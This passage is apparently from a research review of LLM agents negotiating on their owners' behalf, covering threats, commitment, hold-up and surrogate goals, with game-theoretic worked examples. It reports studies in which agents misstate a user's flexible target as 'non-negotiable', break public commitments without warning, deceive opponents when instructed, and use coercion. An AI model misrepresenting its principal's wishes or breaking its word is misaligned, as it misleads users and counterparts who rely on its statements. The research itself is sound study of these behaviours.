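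The researchers rated each agent separately for dominance and for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warm agents reached deals significantly more often. In the lease and job negotiations, which covered several issues, they also earned more points overall. But among completed deals, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more than submissive ones.

Warm agents' overall lead therefore came from avoiding impasses, which implies that an impasse usually scored worse than a deal. The instructions reminded all agents that they could walk away, but the main analysis related results only to warmth and dominance, so it doesn't show whether pressure worked better for agents with good fallbacks.

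Suppose a tough agent gets 60 points from a deal but completes only 70% of its negotiations, while a mild agent gets 50 points and completes 90%. If an impasse is worth nothing, the tough agent averages 42 points and the mild one 45. If each has a fallback worth 40 points, the tough agent averages 54 and the mild one 49. Comparing only completed deals favors the tough agent in both cases, by 60 points to 50.

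The entrants also chose their own instructions, so warm agents may have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how well they prepared. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, which signed the most losing contracts in the supply-chain experiments of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Because it accepts bad deals so readily, toughness may look safer in these results than it would be against a stronger model.

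### Aggressive instructions without fewer deals

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed the agents' instructions and found that a more demanding agent could win more often without losing deals. Their game is a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each tries to be the first to capture two regions secretly assigned to it. Once per turn, a player can open a private negotiation with one opponent, for instance to agree not to attack each other or to ask for troops.

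The researchers told one agent to propose deals that favored itself more, and left its three opponents unchanged. Its win rate over 162 starting positions rose from 22.2% to 30.9%. It completed 95.1% of its negotiations, compared with 93.9% before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main change was that the share of deals that went through without a counteroffer fell from 68.5% to 51.5%.

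An impasse in this game does little harm. Both players keep the troops they have, and the agent can approach another player on its next turn. Shutting an agent out of all negotiations reduced its win rate to 12.3%, which gives an idea of the most harm a refusal could do. Even if a single refusal had ended all of an agent's negotiations for the rest of the game, the break-even refusal rate would have been roughly 47%. About 5% of talks actually failed.

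Agreements are also easy to accept because nothing in the game enforces them. An opponent could accept harsh terms and ignore them later, which a signed contract would prevent. Unmodified agents kept only about 71% of their agreements. When O'Neill and colleagues told an agent to deceive its opponents where necessary, it kept 62%, and its win rate rose to 32.7%, slightly higher than with aggressive bargaining.

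Human players were less compliant than the models, making more counteroffers and abandoning more negotiations. The paper gives their rate of completed deals as 73.5% in one place and 83.5% in another, both well below the models' 94%. An aggressive agent might therefore lose more deals against people than against other agents, the only opponents it faced in the experiment.

People also won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22.0% for the mixed group of models in the same positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, did equally well without bargaining as hard. It won 44.6% of its games while completing 96% of its negotiations, and about 80% of its deals involved no counteroffer.

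O'Neill and colleagues did not vary what players would have if they failed to reach a deal. The board gave some players better positions than others, but the paper reports one average for all of them. Its result is good evidence that language models tolerate tougher terms when a refusal would do little harm to either side. It does not show what happens when an impasse would ruin one or both sides.

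### The model or the instructions?

Owners cannot count on instructions alone to make an agent tough. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up to Project Deal, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each employee's Claude agent talked to them briefly about their tastes, then bargained with the other agents for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

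If an agent failed to trade, its owner presumably kept a book they had already decided to part with. That was a poor fallback but a small loss, and it was much the same for everyone. The re-runs changed the models and instructions, so they don't test whether tough instructions help the less dependent side.

The agents' biggest handicap was how little they knew about their owners. When Anthropic compared an agent's ranking of ten books with its owner's, the two agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An agent that misjudges what its owner wants could hold out for the wrong book.

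The competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues used a single model, so its results can't contradict Anthropic's finding. They show that instructions make a difference when the model is fixed, and *Project Swap* suggests that this difference is smaller than the difference between models.

### Calling a preference non-negotiable

Agents sometimes harden their position without being told to. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiations in which an agent could consult its user, played by another language model, with negotiations in which it had only a written description of the user's wishes. The experiment covered eight models and seven games, two of them from the 2024 benchmark NegotiationArena.

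Agents presented a flexible wish as a fixed requirement in 17.35% of negotiations when a user was present, compared with 2.92% when no user was present. One user described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent then told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable."

Calling the terms final had almost nothing to do with how much an agent earned. The typical correlation within a model was 0.08, so these claims accounted for less than 1% of the variation in payouts. Agents that asked for more in their opening offer tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.39, or about 15% of the variation.

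Both users got nothing if the talks failed, so payouts reflect the losses from refusals, which the net points in CT-Bench leave out. But the correlation doesn't show causation. Agents may have hardened their position mainly when the talks were going badly, which would hide any benefit of doing so. Since neither side ever had a fallback, a claim to be inflexible was always a weak threat. It might have worked better for an agent with a fallback.

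Agents with a user did earn 13.7% more on average, and they bargained harder in other ways, making smaller concessions and spreading them over five offers instead of about three. The gain was 25.9% in the game that Pan and colleagues call Ultimatum. Despite its name, this game lets both players make counteroffers as they divide $100, so the gain came from extended haggling.

Two further versions of the experiment suggest that the agents earned more because they learned something useful from their users, and that their claims of inflexibility contributed little. The gain disappeared when the user answered every question with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you". About half of it returned when the user gave real answers at the start and neutral ones afterwards.

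## Why threats can backfire when both sides need the deal

An agent that can finish the task alone can credibly threaten to leave, because it loses little by leaving. An agent that needs its partner would lose its whole score by leaving, and the partner can work that out, so the agent needs some other way to make its threat believable. If both agents find one, both can lose everything.

### Which threats need commitment

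Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that with some threats, the speaker is only telling the other side what it would do anyway, as when a firm warns that it will match a competitor's price cut. Other threats, such as one to hold a costly strike over a few cents in wages, would hurt the speaker too if carried out, so they are empty unless something binds the speaker to follow through.

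If a partner offers an independent agent 3 points for a chip worth 5, the agent does better by finishing alone and can say so. If the offer is 10 points, leaving would make the agent 5 points worse off, so its threat to leave is a bluff, though carrying it out would do the agent little harm. A mutually dependent agent with no fallback is bluffing if it threatens to leave, whatever the offer, because a deal that leaves it with even 5 points is better than nothing.

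Such an agent can make its threat credible only through commitment. In Schelling's example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Refusing to go higher is not credible by itself. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them. If the seller knows about the bet, their best option is to accept $16,000, unless they pay the third person a small sum to cancel it.

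Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory. He then saw it repeatedly in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

A negotiator with fixed instructions can be harder to push than the person they represent. Schelling adds that this works only if the other side can see the instructions and knows that nobody can change them in time. The owner of an AI agent could try something similar by installing software that blocks any contract below a certain score, but proving this to the other side is hard. In Pan and colleagues' negotiations, agents called their targets non-negotiable, but their counterparts had no way to inspect the instructions. Instructions also commit the owner to very little if the owner can rewrite them in a minute.

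A reputation for being unreasonable may make a threat more convincing. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Judging by the minimum acceptable offers they gave in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games, Mistral 7B could credibly threaten to refuse an offer of a third of the money, but GPT-5 mini could not.

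### Two games with Colored Trails scores

Wyse and colleagues' scoring rules are enough to build two small games, although the researchers did not analyze their boards this way. In each game, the agents decide at the same time whether to hold firm or yield.

Under mutual dependence, an agent that holds firm demands the maximum payment of 20 points on top of an even swap. Under one-sided dependence, the independent side holds firm by demanding 20 points for a chip worth 5, and the dependent side does so by refusing to pay. If both yield, the payment is 5 points. In both games, two agents that hold firm stop cooperating.

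| Choices | Mutual dependence: first agent, second agent | One-sided dependence: independent side, dependent side |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 70, 70 | 70, 70 |
| Only the first holds firm | 90, 50 | 85, 55 |
| Only the second holds firm | 50, 90 | 65, 75 |
| Both hold firm | 0, 0 | 70, 0 |

In the mutually dependent game, each agent scores best by doing the opposite of what its partner does. Holding firm earns 90 instead of 70 if the partner yields, but 0 instead of 50 if the partner also holds firm. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which one agent holds firm and the other yields, but the scores don't determine which agent gets the 90. Schelling describes a similar game in which whoever commits first gets the better deal, but both players get nothing if both commit.

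If neither agent can commit first, there is a third equilibrium in which each chooses at random. Let p be the chance that the partner holds firm. Yielding earns 50p + 70(1 − p) on average, and holding firm earns 90(1 − p). An agent will choose at random only if these averages are equal, which happens when p is 2/7, or about 29%. Both agents then hold firm in 4/49 of negotiations, so the talks fail about 8% of the time.

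Each agent's expected score is 64.3 points, although both would get 70 if neither could make the threat. The 29% threshold is higher than the 22% break-even refusal rate for the same demand because here the milder choice is also risky, since an agent that yields to a firm partner gets only 50.

Larger demands make the talks more likely to fail. If holding firm means demanding x points beyond an even swap, the same calculation gives each agent a probability p = x/70 of holding firm. The talks fail when both do, which has probability (x/70)², so doubling the demand quadruples the chance of failure. A demand for 8 extra points makes the talks fail 1.3% of the time and leaves each agent with 69.1 points on average. Without the 20-point cap, a demand for 35 would make them fail 25% of the time and reduce the average to 52.5.

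Under one-sided dependence, the independent side always does better by holding firm. If its partner yields, it gets 85 by holding firm and 70 by yielding. If its partner holds firm, it gets 70 by holding firm and 65 by yielding. The dependent side can predict this, so it yields and gets 55 instead of nothing. This is the only equilibrium, so the talks never fail. The independent side would have reason to yield to a firm partner only if its fallback were below 65.

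The dependent side could still do better by committing first. If it could prove it was unable to pay more than 10 points, a self-interested partner would accept, and the dependent side would score 65 instead of 55. But if the dependent side misjudged the chip's value and committed to paying no more than 4, the independent side would walk away and the dependent side would score nothing.

Unequal power does not guarantee agreement. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, identifies two opposing effects. A weak bargainer is more likely to accept a given offer, but its weakness encourages the other side to demand more, and larger demands are more likely to be refused. Powell considers the net effect unclear. In the one-sided game, the 20-point cap limits the second effect.

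### When commitments collide

Two negotiators can commit to incompatible terms without either intending to cause an impasse. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as an unbreakable promise. When two people negotiate face to face, the first to make an offer with those words wins. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and if the offers are incompatible, no sale is possible. Someone who cannot receive messages may have an advantage, because the other side knows that only it can prevent an impasse, by not making a conflicting commitment.

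Real commitments are rarely so absolute. In 1982, Vincent Crawford modeled negotiations in which neither side knows in advance how firmly it will be committed. Each side first makes a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. The talks fail if both stick to their demands. Surprisingly, when a large loss from backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse, according to the summary of the model in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011).

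A simplified version with the mutual-dependence scores shows why. Suppose an agent that tries to commit has a 10% chance of being bound and can otherwise back down without penalty. If only one agent is bound, it gets 90 and its partner gets 50. If both are bound, neither gets anything. If neither is bound, they settle for 70 each.

Trying to commit raises an agent's average payoff from 70 to 72 if its partner does not try, and from 68 to 69.3 if its partner does. Both agents therefore try, whatever they expect of each other. As a result, 1% of their talks fail, and each agent averages 69.3 instead of the 70 it would get if neither tried.

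If an attempt had a 50% chance of binding the agent, an agent whose partner tried to commit would earn an average of 52.5 by trying too and 60 by holding back. One agent trying while the other held back would then be stable, and their talks would never fail. Weak commitments cause fewer collisions but are more tempting to make. A language model can freely write "final offer" and usually back down later, which resembles the 10% case more than the 50% one.

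The size of a demand also affects whether the other side can resist it. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models negotiators who can commit because conceding carries a penalty. Their ability to commit depends on both sides' demands, and a milder demand makes it harder for the opponent to commit to refusing it. An agent that needs its partner therefore has a reason to moderate its demand, even if it plans to insist on it.

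Commitment can also come from a reputation for stubbornness. In a model published by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul in 2000, there is a small chance that a negotiator is obstinate and will never accept less than a certain share. This gives an ordinary negotiator a reason to imitate an obstinate one. If both sides do this, each waits for the other to concede, and the longer they wait, the more likely it seems that the other side really is obstinate. The delay wastes part of the surplus even if both negotiators are only pretending.

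### How often people fail to agree

People often fail to agree even when that leaves both with nothing. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which pairs had to divide 100 lottery tickets before a deadline. Each ticket gave its owner a 1% chance of winning a prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. The players could exchange messages and proposals freely, but got nothing if they missed the deadline. Depending on what the players knew, between 8% and 33% of pairs reached no agreement.

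Impasses were most common when both players knew enough to argue for more than one fair division, or when they were unsure what their partner knew. One fair division gives each player 50 tickets. Another gives 80 to the player with the $5 prize and 20 to the other, so that both win $4 on average. Roth suggested that players who could argue for either division were in effect playing a game with two choices each, like the mutual-dependence game.

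In a simple version of this game, the player with the $5 prize demands either 80 tickets or 50, and the other player demands either 50 or 20. In the mixed equilibrium, the first player asks for 80 in 60% of negotiations and the second asks for 50 in 37.5%. Talks fail when both happen, which is 22.5% of the time. Crawford reports that Roth's explanation gave rates close to those observed, but that it fit a later, more comprehensive experiment less well.

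### The trucking experiment

In *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960), Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss tested whether the ability to make threats helps negotiators. Two players ran imaginary trucking companies called Acme and Bolt. Each trip paid 60 cents minus one cent for every second it took. The shortest route for both trucks included a stretch of one-lane road, which they entered from opposite ends, so one had to let the other through. Each player also had a longer private route, but taking it lost at least 10 cents per trip.

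In some pairs, one or both players controlled a gate that could block the other player from the short road. The table shows average profits in cents over 20 trips, rounded to the nearest cent.

| Who had a gate | Acme | Bolt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 122 | 81 | 203 |
| Acme only | −119 | −287 | −406 |
| Both players | −407 | −469 | −875 |

Acme did worse with a gate than without one, even when Bolt had no gate. Bolt lost less when only Acme had a gate than when both did, so having its own gate did not protect it. When both had gates, each player lost more than twice the roughly 200 cents it would have lost by making 20 trips on the long route without delay.

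Acme's gate let it hurt Bolt, but Acme still needed Bolt's cooperation because its own fallback was a slow, unprofitable trip. Unlike an agent that can finish a Colored Trails board alone, Acme had no good alternative to cooperating.

Later researchers questioned how far these results apply. The players were competing for imaginary money, which may have made punishing a rival more tempting than earning a profit. When Philip Gallo ran a version with real money in 1966, players cooperated much more. Closing a gate was also both a threat and a punishment, because it immediately delayed the other player's truck. Shomer, Davis and Kelley separated the two in experiments published the same year and found that being able to threaten did not in itself make players do worse. Some pairs used threats as signals to work out who should go first.

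The experiment is therefore better evidence about the harm from using a threat than about the harm from merely having one available. The two are harder to separate in an ultimatum, because carrying out the threat ends the cooperation both sides need.

### Threats and broken agreements between AI agents

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, gave AI agents a problem much like the mutual-dependence game. Two agents buy from a shared supply of resources, such as wood, stone and gold, to complete private projects. They exchange up to five messages each and then choose their purchases independently. If their combined requests exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing for that round. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, against copies of themselves and against each other.

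The agents asked for too much in 15.7% of rounds. The rate was 24.7% when their goals conflicted most and 6.9% when both could get everything they wanted. Nothing the agents said was binding, but talking still helped. In the scenarios with the most conflict, copies of the same model overdrew the supply in about 78% of rounds when they could not exchange messages and about 30% when they could.

Threats appeared in only 68 of the 2,880 rounds (2.4%). The published percentages imply that both agents got nothing in about 19 of those 68 rounds (28%), compared with about 15% of the rounds without a threat. This doesn't show that the threats caused the failures, because agents may have made more threats when their goals conflicted, and those rounds were more likely to fail anyway. The threat counts may also be inaccurate, because a language model labeled the threats and the sample of 40 rounds that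 people checked contained only two.

Broken commitments were a much more common problem than threats. In 17.1% of rounds, an agent publicly stated what it would do and then did something else without warning. This happened in 41.7% of rounds in which the agents overdrew the supply and 7.4% of rounds with the best possible joint result. By these figures, about ten times as many overdrawn rounds involved a broken commitment as a threat.

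Some agents seemed to forget what they had proposed. In their private reasoning, they worked out a new purchase without mentioning the earlier plan. Others got their partner to accept a plan, then noticed a more rewarding option and took it. For one pair of models, Yao and colleagues also showed each agent the other's projects from the start. Overdrawn rounds fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, but broken commitments fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%.

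An agent that doesn't reliably do what it says has trouble making credible threats as well as credible promises. Its partner may ignore a genuine ultimatum, assuming the agent will soon forget it too. Giving in may not help the partner, because the agent could agree to the new terms and then take more than its share.

Failures in this game were usually temporary. When the scenario stayed the same after agents overdrew the supply, they repeated the same purchases only 0.6% of the time, and 83.3% of the rounds after a failure produced some reward. Taking turns could have settled many conflicts, but when the scenario stayed the same, the agent with the higher reward changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time. Two agents that took turns getting 90 and 50 in the mutual-dependence game would average 70 each with no risk of collision.

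In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. Coercive agents got their preferred slot in about half of runs, but nearly as many runs ended with no meeting.

### Making a failed threat less costly

An agent that needs its partner can limit the damage by making smaller threats. Schelling notes that a donor country's threat to end all aid may not be believable, because ending it would obviously hurt both sides. A threat to cut a little aid for each misuse of funds is easier to believe, and the donor can show that it is serious without destroying the relationship. A buyer that depends on a supplier could threaten to delay one order instead of canceling the whole contract. This works only if cooperation can be divided into parts. If a single missing component stops production, even a small threat may put the whole deal at risk.

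Once a threat has failed, both sides would benefit if the speaker could withdraw it, but they may disagree about how. Backing down makes the speaker's next threat less believable. Schelling suggests that the other side help the speaker reinterpret its earlier position so that a moderate concession seems consistent with it. The other side must also avoid treating the concession as a surrender, or the speaker won't make it.

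### Surrogate goals

A more unusual proposal, the surrogate goal, changes what a threatener would do if its threat failed. It aims to make carrying out the threat harmless to the target without making the threat less effective. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob has an AI agent make decisions for his business and Alice wants him to leave the local market. She threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business if he stays.

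Bob tells his agent to care just as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn $100 instead. The new threat costs her the same to carry out and is equally likely to make Bob's agent give in. But if the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob's business is not harmed.

Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300, the advertisements would cost him $500, and his agent gives in 60% of the time. Bob's average loss is $380 if Alice threatens to run the advertisements and $180 if she threatens to burn the money. Either way, Alice gets what she wants equally often and pays the same amount when she doesn't. Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in, but if Alice had also committed to carrying out her threat, the advertisements would run. A surrogate goal also leaves the chance of giving in unchanged, so nobody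 has to decide in advance who ought to win.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat ordinary threats and threats to burn money alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with two equally expensive threats, one of each kind, and sampled each model's decision 20 times. The simplest method was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt. Another was to fine-tune a model (train it further) on examples of the desired responses.

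A third method divided the task into three separate requests. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The researchers separated the steps to keep the model from noticing that the original threat was harmless and refusing it more often as a result. In a variation, they also fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

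Fine-tuning and the three-step method both closely matched the models' usual responses, while the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to a threat. The researchers included these scenarios because an agent with a surrogate goal shouldn't waste resources trying to prevent every such fire. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and over 10 for the simple prompt when models answered without reasoning first.

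The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may not share some of their weaknesses. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers had to tell the models to ignore such threats before measuring whether a surrogate goal made any difference.

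The proposal also requires Alice to believe that Bob's agent cares about burned money, and Bob has an obvious reason to pretend that it does. Even if she believes it, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, because both threats work equally well. To give her one, Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of real harm. But if Alice doesn't understand the arrangement and threatens the advertisements anyway, he has changed how his agent responds to an ordinary threat, possibly for the worse.

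It can also be hard to find an equivalent threat. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Bob might respond to hostile advertisements with favorable ones of his own, but he has no clear equivalent response when Alice burns money. A threat that would draw in a third party is similarly hard to replace. The threats may also cost Alice different amounts. If she competes with Bob, the advertisements might bring her customers, so burning $100 would be more expensive for her.

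An ultimatum raises a further difficulty because the agent making it threatens to stop helping. On a mutually dependent board, an impasse leaves both agents with 0. To replace this with a threat that doesn't harm its partner, the threatening agent would respond to a refusal by completing an even swap and then destroying its own 70 points. It would still end with 0, but its partner would keep 70. The threatening agent would have to commit in advance to helping a partner that had just refused its terms, and then to giving up everything it had earned.

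The experiment tested only how the target of a threat responds. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat, which would also show whether those agents are willing to switch to the harmless kind.

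## When dependence shifts during the deal

Two parties can depend on each other equally when they agree to work together, but unequally once one of them has paid or done its share. If the other side then names new terms and calls them final, the party that went first has more to lose by refusing. Economists call this hold-up, which means using a partner's sunk investment to force worse terms on it.

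### The cost of going first

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a seller that can adapt a piece of equipment to one buyer's site. This team is different from the one that ran the resource-sharing game. Adapting the unit costs the seller $8,000 and raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, so the pair gains $4,000 overall. Nobody else has any use for the unit, and the two sides settle the price only after the seller has decided whether to adapt it.

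Once the seller has spent the 8, it can't get the money back. If the buyer makes a final offer of 1, the seller loses 7 by accepting and 8 by refusing, so it accepts. A seller that foresees this doesn't adapt the unit, and the pair never gets the extra 4.

Hold-up can occur even with a less greedy buyer. Adapting adds 12 to the unit's value, so the seller recovers its cost only if the price rises by at least 8, or two-thirds of the added value. If the two sides always split the unit's value evenly, adapting would raise the price from 5 to 11, and the seller would still lose 2. An ultimatum increases that loss by cutting the seller's share of the added value from half to almost nothing.

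A contract can't directly make payment depend on whether the seller adapts, because in this example the buyer can see this but no court can verify it. The parties can instead use an option, which lets the buyer purchase the unit for 15 after seeing what the seller did. Under a firm option, a buyer that declines to pay 15 gets no unit. It will therefore buy an adapted unit worth 22 and decline an unadapted one worth 10, so the seller earns 7 by adapting and nothing otherwise.

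Under a renegotiable option, the buyer can decline and then make its own offer. In theory this removes the protection completely, because the buyer would rather offer 1 than pay 15.

### Five contracts

Yao and colleagues tested these predictions with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Opus sold to Sol, Sol sold to Opus, and Sol sold to a copy of itself. Each pairing played 96 business scenarios under five contracts, for 1,440 games in all. Each agent received the full rules and an instruction to maximize its own side's profit. Both agents first decided whether to take part, and then the seller decided whether to adapt. The two agents had no further dealings after that.

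Four of the contracts come from *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011), a laboratory experiment with 960 people. The table shows how often both sides took part and the seller adapted.

| Contract | After the seller's decision | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Buyer makes a final offer | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | Same, but the rules mention 15 as a common price | Not tested | 0% |
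| Fixed price | Sale at 15 takes place automatically | 23.4% | 0% |
| Firm option | Buyer pays 15 or there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | Buyer pays 15 or makes its own final offer | 67.2% | 0% |

The AI sellers adapted in all 288 games with a firm option and in none of the 864 games with a reference price, a renegotiable option or no contract. With a fixed price, every buyer refused to sign, because a seller guaranteed 15 has no reason to adapt and the buyer would pay 15 for a unit worth 10.

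In one game with a renegotiable option, an Opus seller reasoned that the buyer would do better by declining the option "and offering about 0, which I would accept." The buyer declined, offered 1, and the seller accepted. All 864 games with such an option ended in a sale, almost always at a price of 0 or 1. The sellers accepted final offers as readily as the textbook responder in the ultimatum game.

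No seller had adapted in those games, so the researchers tested what buyers would pay for an adapted unit by telling separate copies of the buyers that the seller had already adapted. No buyer offered more than 1 for a unit worth 22, even when the researchers tripled all the amounts and the unit was worth 66, so the sellers had been right to expect no reward for adapting.

The experiment leaves out the seller's reply to such an offer. A seller that has just spent 8 might refuse an offer of 1 on principle, as many people would, and buyers that expected this would have to offer more. The agents' behavior with unadapted units suggests that the seller would accept, but the sellers of those units had not lost anything.

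### Why people invest anyway

People adapted more often with a firm option than with no contract, which is easy to explain. They also adapted more often with a renegotiable option, which is more puzzling because the buyer is then just as free to name a price as with no contract. According to Yao and colleagues, standard models of fairness, in which people care about each other's payoffs, predict the same rate of investment with a renegotiable option as with no contract. These models could explain why 41.5% of pairs invested without a contract, but not why 67.2% did with the renegotiable option.

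Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract acts as a reference point, a benchmark for what each side feels entitled to. The price of 15 would make a good benchmark because it repays the seller's 8 and leaves each side a profit of 7. A buyer who has signed a contract naming that price may feel uncomfortable offering 1, and the seller may count on that.

The AI agents showed no sign of this. Mentioning 15 as a common price changed nothing, and neither did writing it into a renegotiable option. People were never tested with only a reference price, so we can't tell whether the number alone would have influenced them or whether they had to sign something first.

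The comparison between people and agents is also loose. The human figures come from 53 to 64 pairs per contract, who played for different stakes and saw different instructions than the agents did. But the gap between 67% and zero is too large for these differences to explain.

### Calculation or memory?

Hold-up is a standard topic in economics courses, so the agents might have been repeating an answer from their training data. They might also have acted as they did only because their instructions were to maximize profit.

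Yao and colleagues checked the second possibility by removing that instruction. They also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding, which could have prompted the same calculation. Sellers still adapted in every game with a firm option and in no game with a renegotiable option or no contract. But one of the two versions of the rules still described the payoffs as profit, and all the agents still acted as a company's sales or procurement agent. An agent with broader goals, such as keeping a customer happy, might behave differently.

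To test for memorized answers, the researchers changed the numbers so that adapting under a firm option became a mistake. In one scenario, adapting cost 8 and raised the unit's value from 14 to 42, but the option price was 10. The buyer would pay 10 even for the unadapted unit, so adapting would waste 8. None of the 48 sellers in games of this kind adapted, although a seller following the rule "adapt if the price covers the cost" would have.

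In other scenarios, adapting secured the sale but at a loss, as when adapting cost 30 and the option price was 21. The evidence here is limited because Sol sellers refused to sign these contracts, and only nine games, all with Opus sellers, reached the decision. The seller did not adapt in any of the nine.

### When the investor names the price

In the contract games, the side that had invested never made the final offer. Yao and colleagues ran a separate test in which the buyer chose an investment level from 0 to 3 and a simple pricing program acted as the seller. Either the program or the buyer named a final price.

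In one scenario, a film studio could prepare its stage for a supplier's motion-capture system. The service was worth 80 to the studio without preparation and 167.5 with level 2 preparation, which cost 30. When the supplier's program named the final price, its best choice was always 0.5 below the studio's value. The studio would never recover its preparation costs, so it should have invested nothing. When the studio named the price, it could offer 0.5, the lowest amount the program would accept, and keep the rest. It would then earn 137 with level 2 preparation, compared with 79.5 without any.

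Opus and Sol chose the most profitable level of investment in all 768 of their decisions, investing only when they, rather than the program, set the price. In the film studio scenario, the pair's combined gain is 137.5 if the studio sets the price and 80 if the program does. Both cases end with an ultimatum that takes nearly everything. An ultimatum from the investor doesn't reduce the combined gain, because the investor then receives the full benefit of its own spending.

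Smaller models often had this power but failed to use it. When they named the price, GPT-5.6 Luna earned on average 88.9 less than it could have, out of a possible 137.0, and Claude Haiku 5.5 earned 31.8 less. Most of the loss came from offering the program far more than it needed. Telling the models exactly which prices the program would accept cut the loss to 37.2 for Luna and 5.1 for Haiku.

### Who gains and who loses

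In the contract games, an ultimatum can benefit the side that makes it while leaving the pair worse off. The table is based on the assumption that a buyer free to name its own price offers 0. If it offers 1 instead, the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1.

| Outcome | Seller | Buyer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm option at 15, seller adapts | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Buyer names a final price, seller does not adapt | 0 | 10 | 10 |
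| Buyer names a final price, seller adapts anyway | −8 | 22 | 14 |
| Firm option at 11, seller adapts | 3 | 11 | 14 |

Compared with a firm option at 15, the power to name a final price earns the buyer 3 more and the seller 7 less. The difference of 4 is the value lost because the adaptation never happened. This loss is easy to miss because all 864 games ended in a sale, so an evaluation that counted only agreements would have given the agents a perfect score.

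The break-even refusal rate also does not capture the loss, because no seller here rejected an offer. The loss occurred earlier, when the seller predicted the ultimatum and decided not to invest. An agent that wants a partner to invest has to consider how its bargaining power affects the partner's plans as well as the partner's reply.

The last row of the table shows that the buyer could do better still by giving up its ultimatum in exchange for a firm option at 11, which would leave the buyer with 11 instead of 10 and the seller with 3 instead of nothing. Any option price between 10 and 12 would make both sides better off than they are when the buyer names the price. Below 10, the buyer would exercise the option even on an unadapted unit, and above 12, it would prefer to keep its ultimatum. The experiment offered the agents a ready-made contract at a set price, so it doesn't show whether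 a buyer agent would propose one itself.

The buyer's promise not to make another offer also has to be believable. Suppose the seller has adapted the unit and the buyer lets a firm option lapse. A sale at 5 would leave the seller with a loss of 3 instead of 8 and give the buyer a unit worth 22, so both would prefer that sale to keeping the contract. A seller that expects this has no more protection than under a renegotiable option. In the experiment, the rules made a later sale impossible. A real buyer and seller would need some other commitment, such as a third party that would block the sale or collect a large penalty for it.

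In theory, a good fallback for the buyer can also protect the seller's investment, if the two haggle as equals. Suppose the buyer could get a benefit of 12 from another supplier. An unadapted unit is worth only 10, so the seller earns nothing unless it adapts. An adapted unit is worth 22, and an even split would give the buyer 11, less than its fallback. Under the outside-option principle, the buyer therefore gets 12 and the seller gets the remaining 10, for a profit of 2 after costs. The seller would keep all the value of further improvements until the unit was worth 24, when an even split would match the buyer's fallback. In a 2004 experiment by Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek that Yao and colleagues cite, people still invested less than the ideal amount with such fallbacks. When the fallback was too weak to affect the price, hold-up did less harm than theory predicted.

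### Controlling the last squares

Dependence can also shift in Colored Trails without any change to the contract. On some mutually dependent boards, both squares next to the goal are the same color. Both players need help at the start, but only the player with chips of that color can use its own chips to move onto the last square before the goal. Once this player has received the help it needs, the dependence becomes one-sided.

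In the version of the game where players promise to pay for each other's moves, the controlling player can break its promise. It then saves one chip, worth 5 points, and its partner scores nothing. Wyse and colleagues found that controlling players broke 30% of their promises at these squares without a contract and 21% with a points contract.

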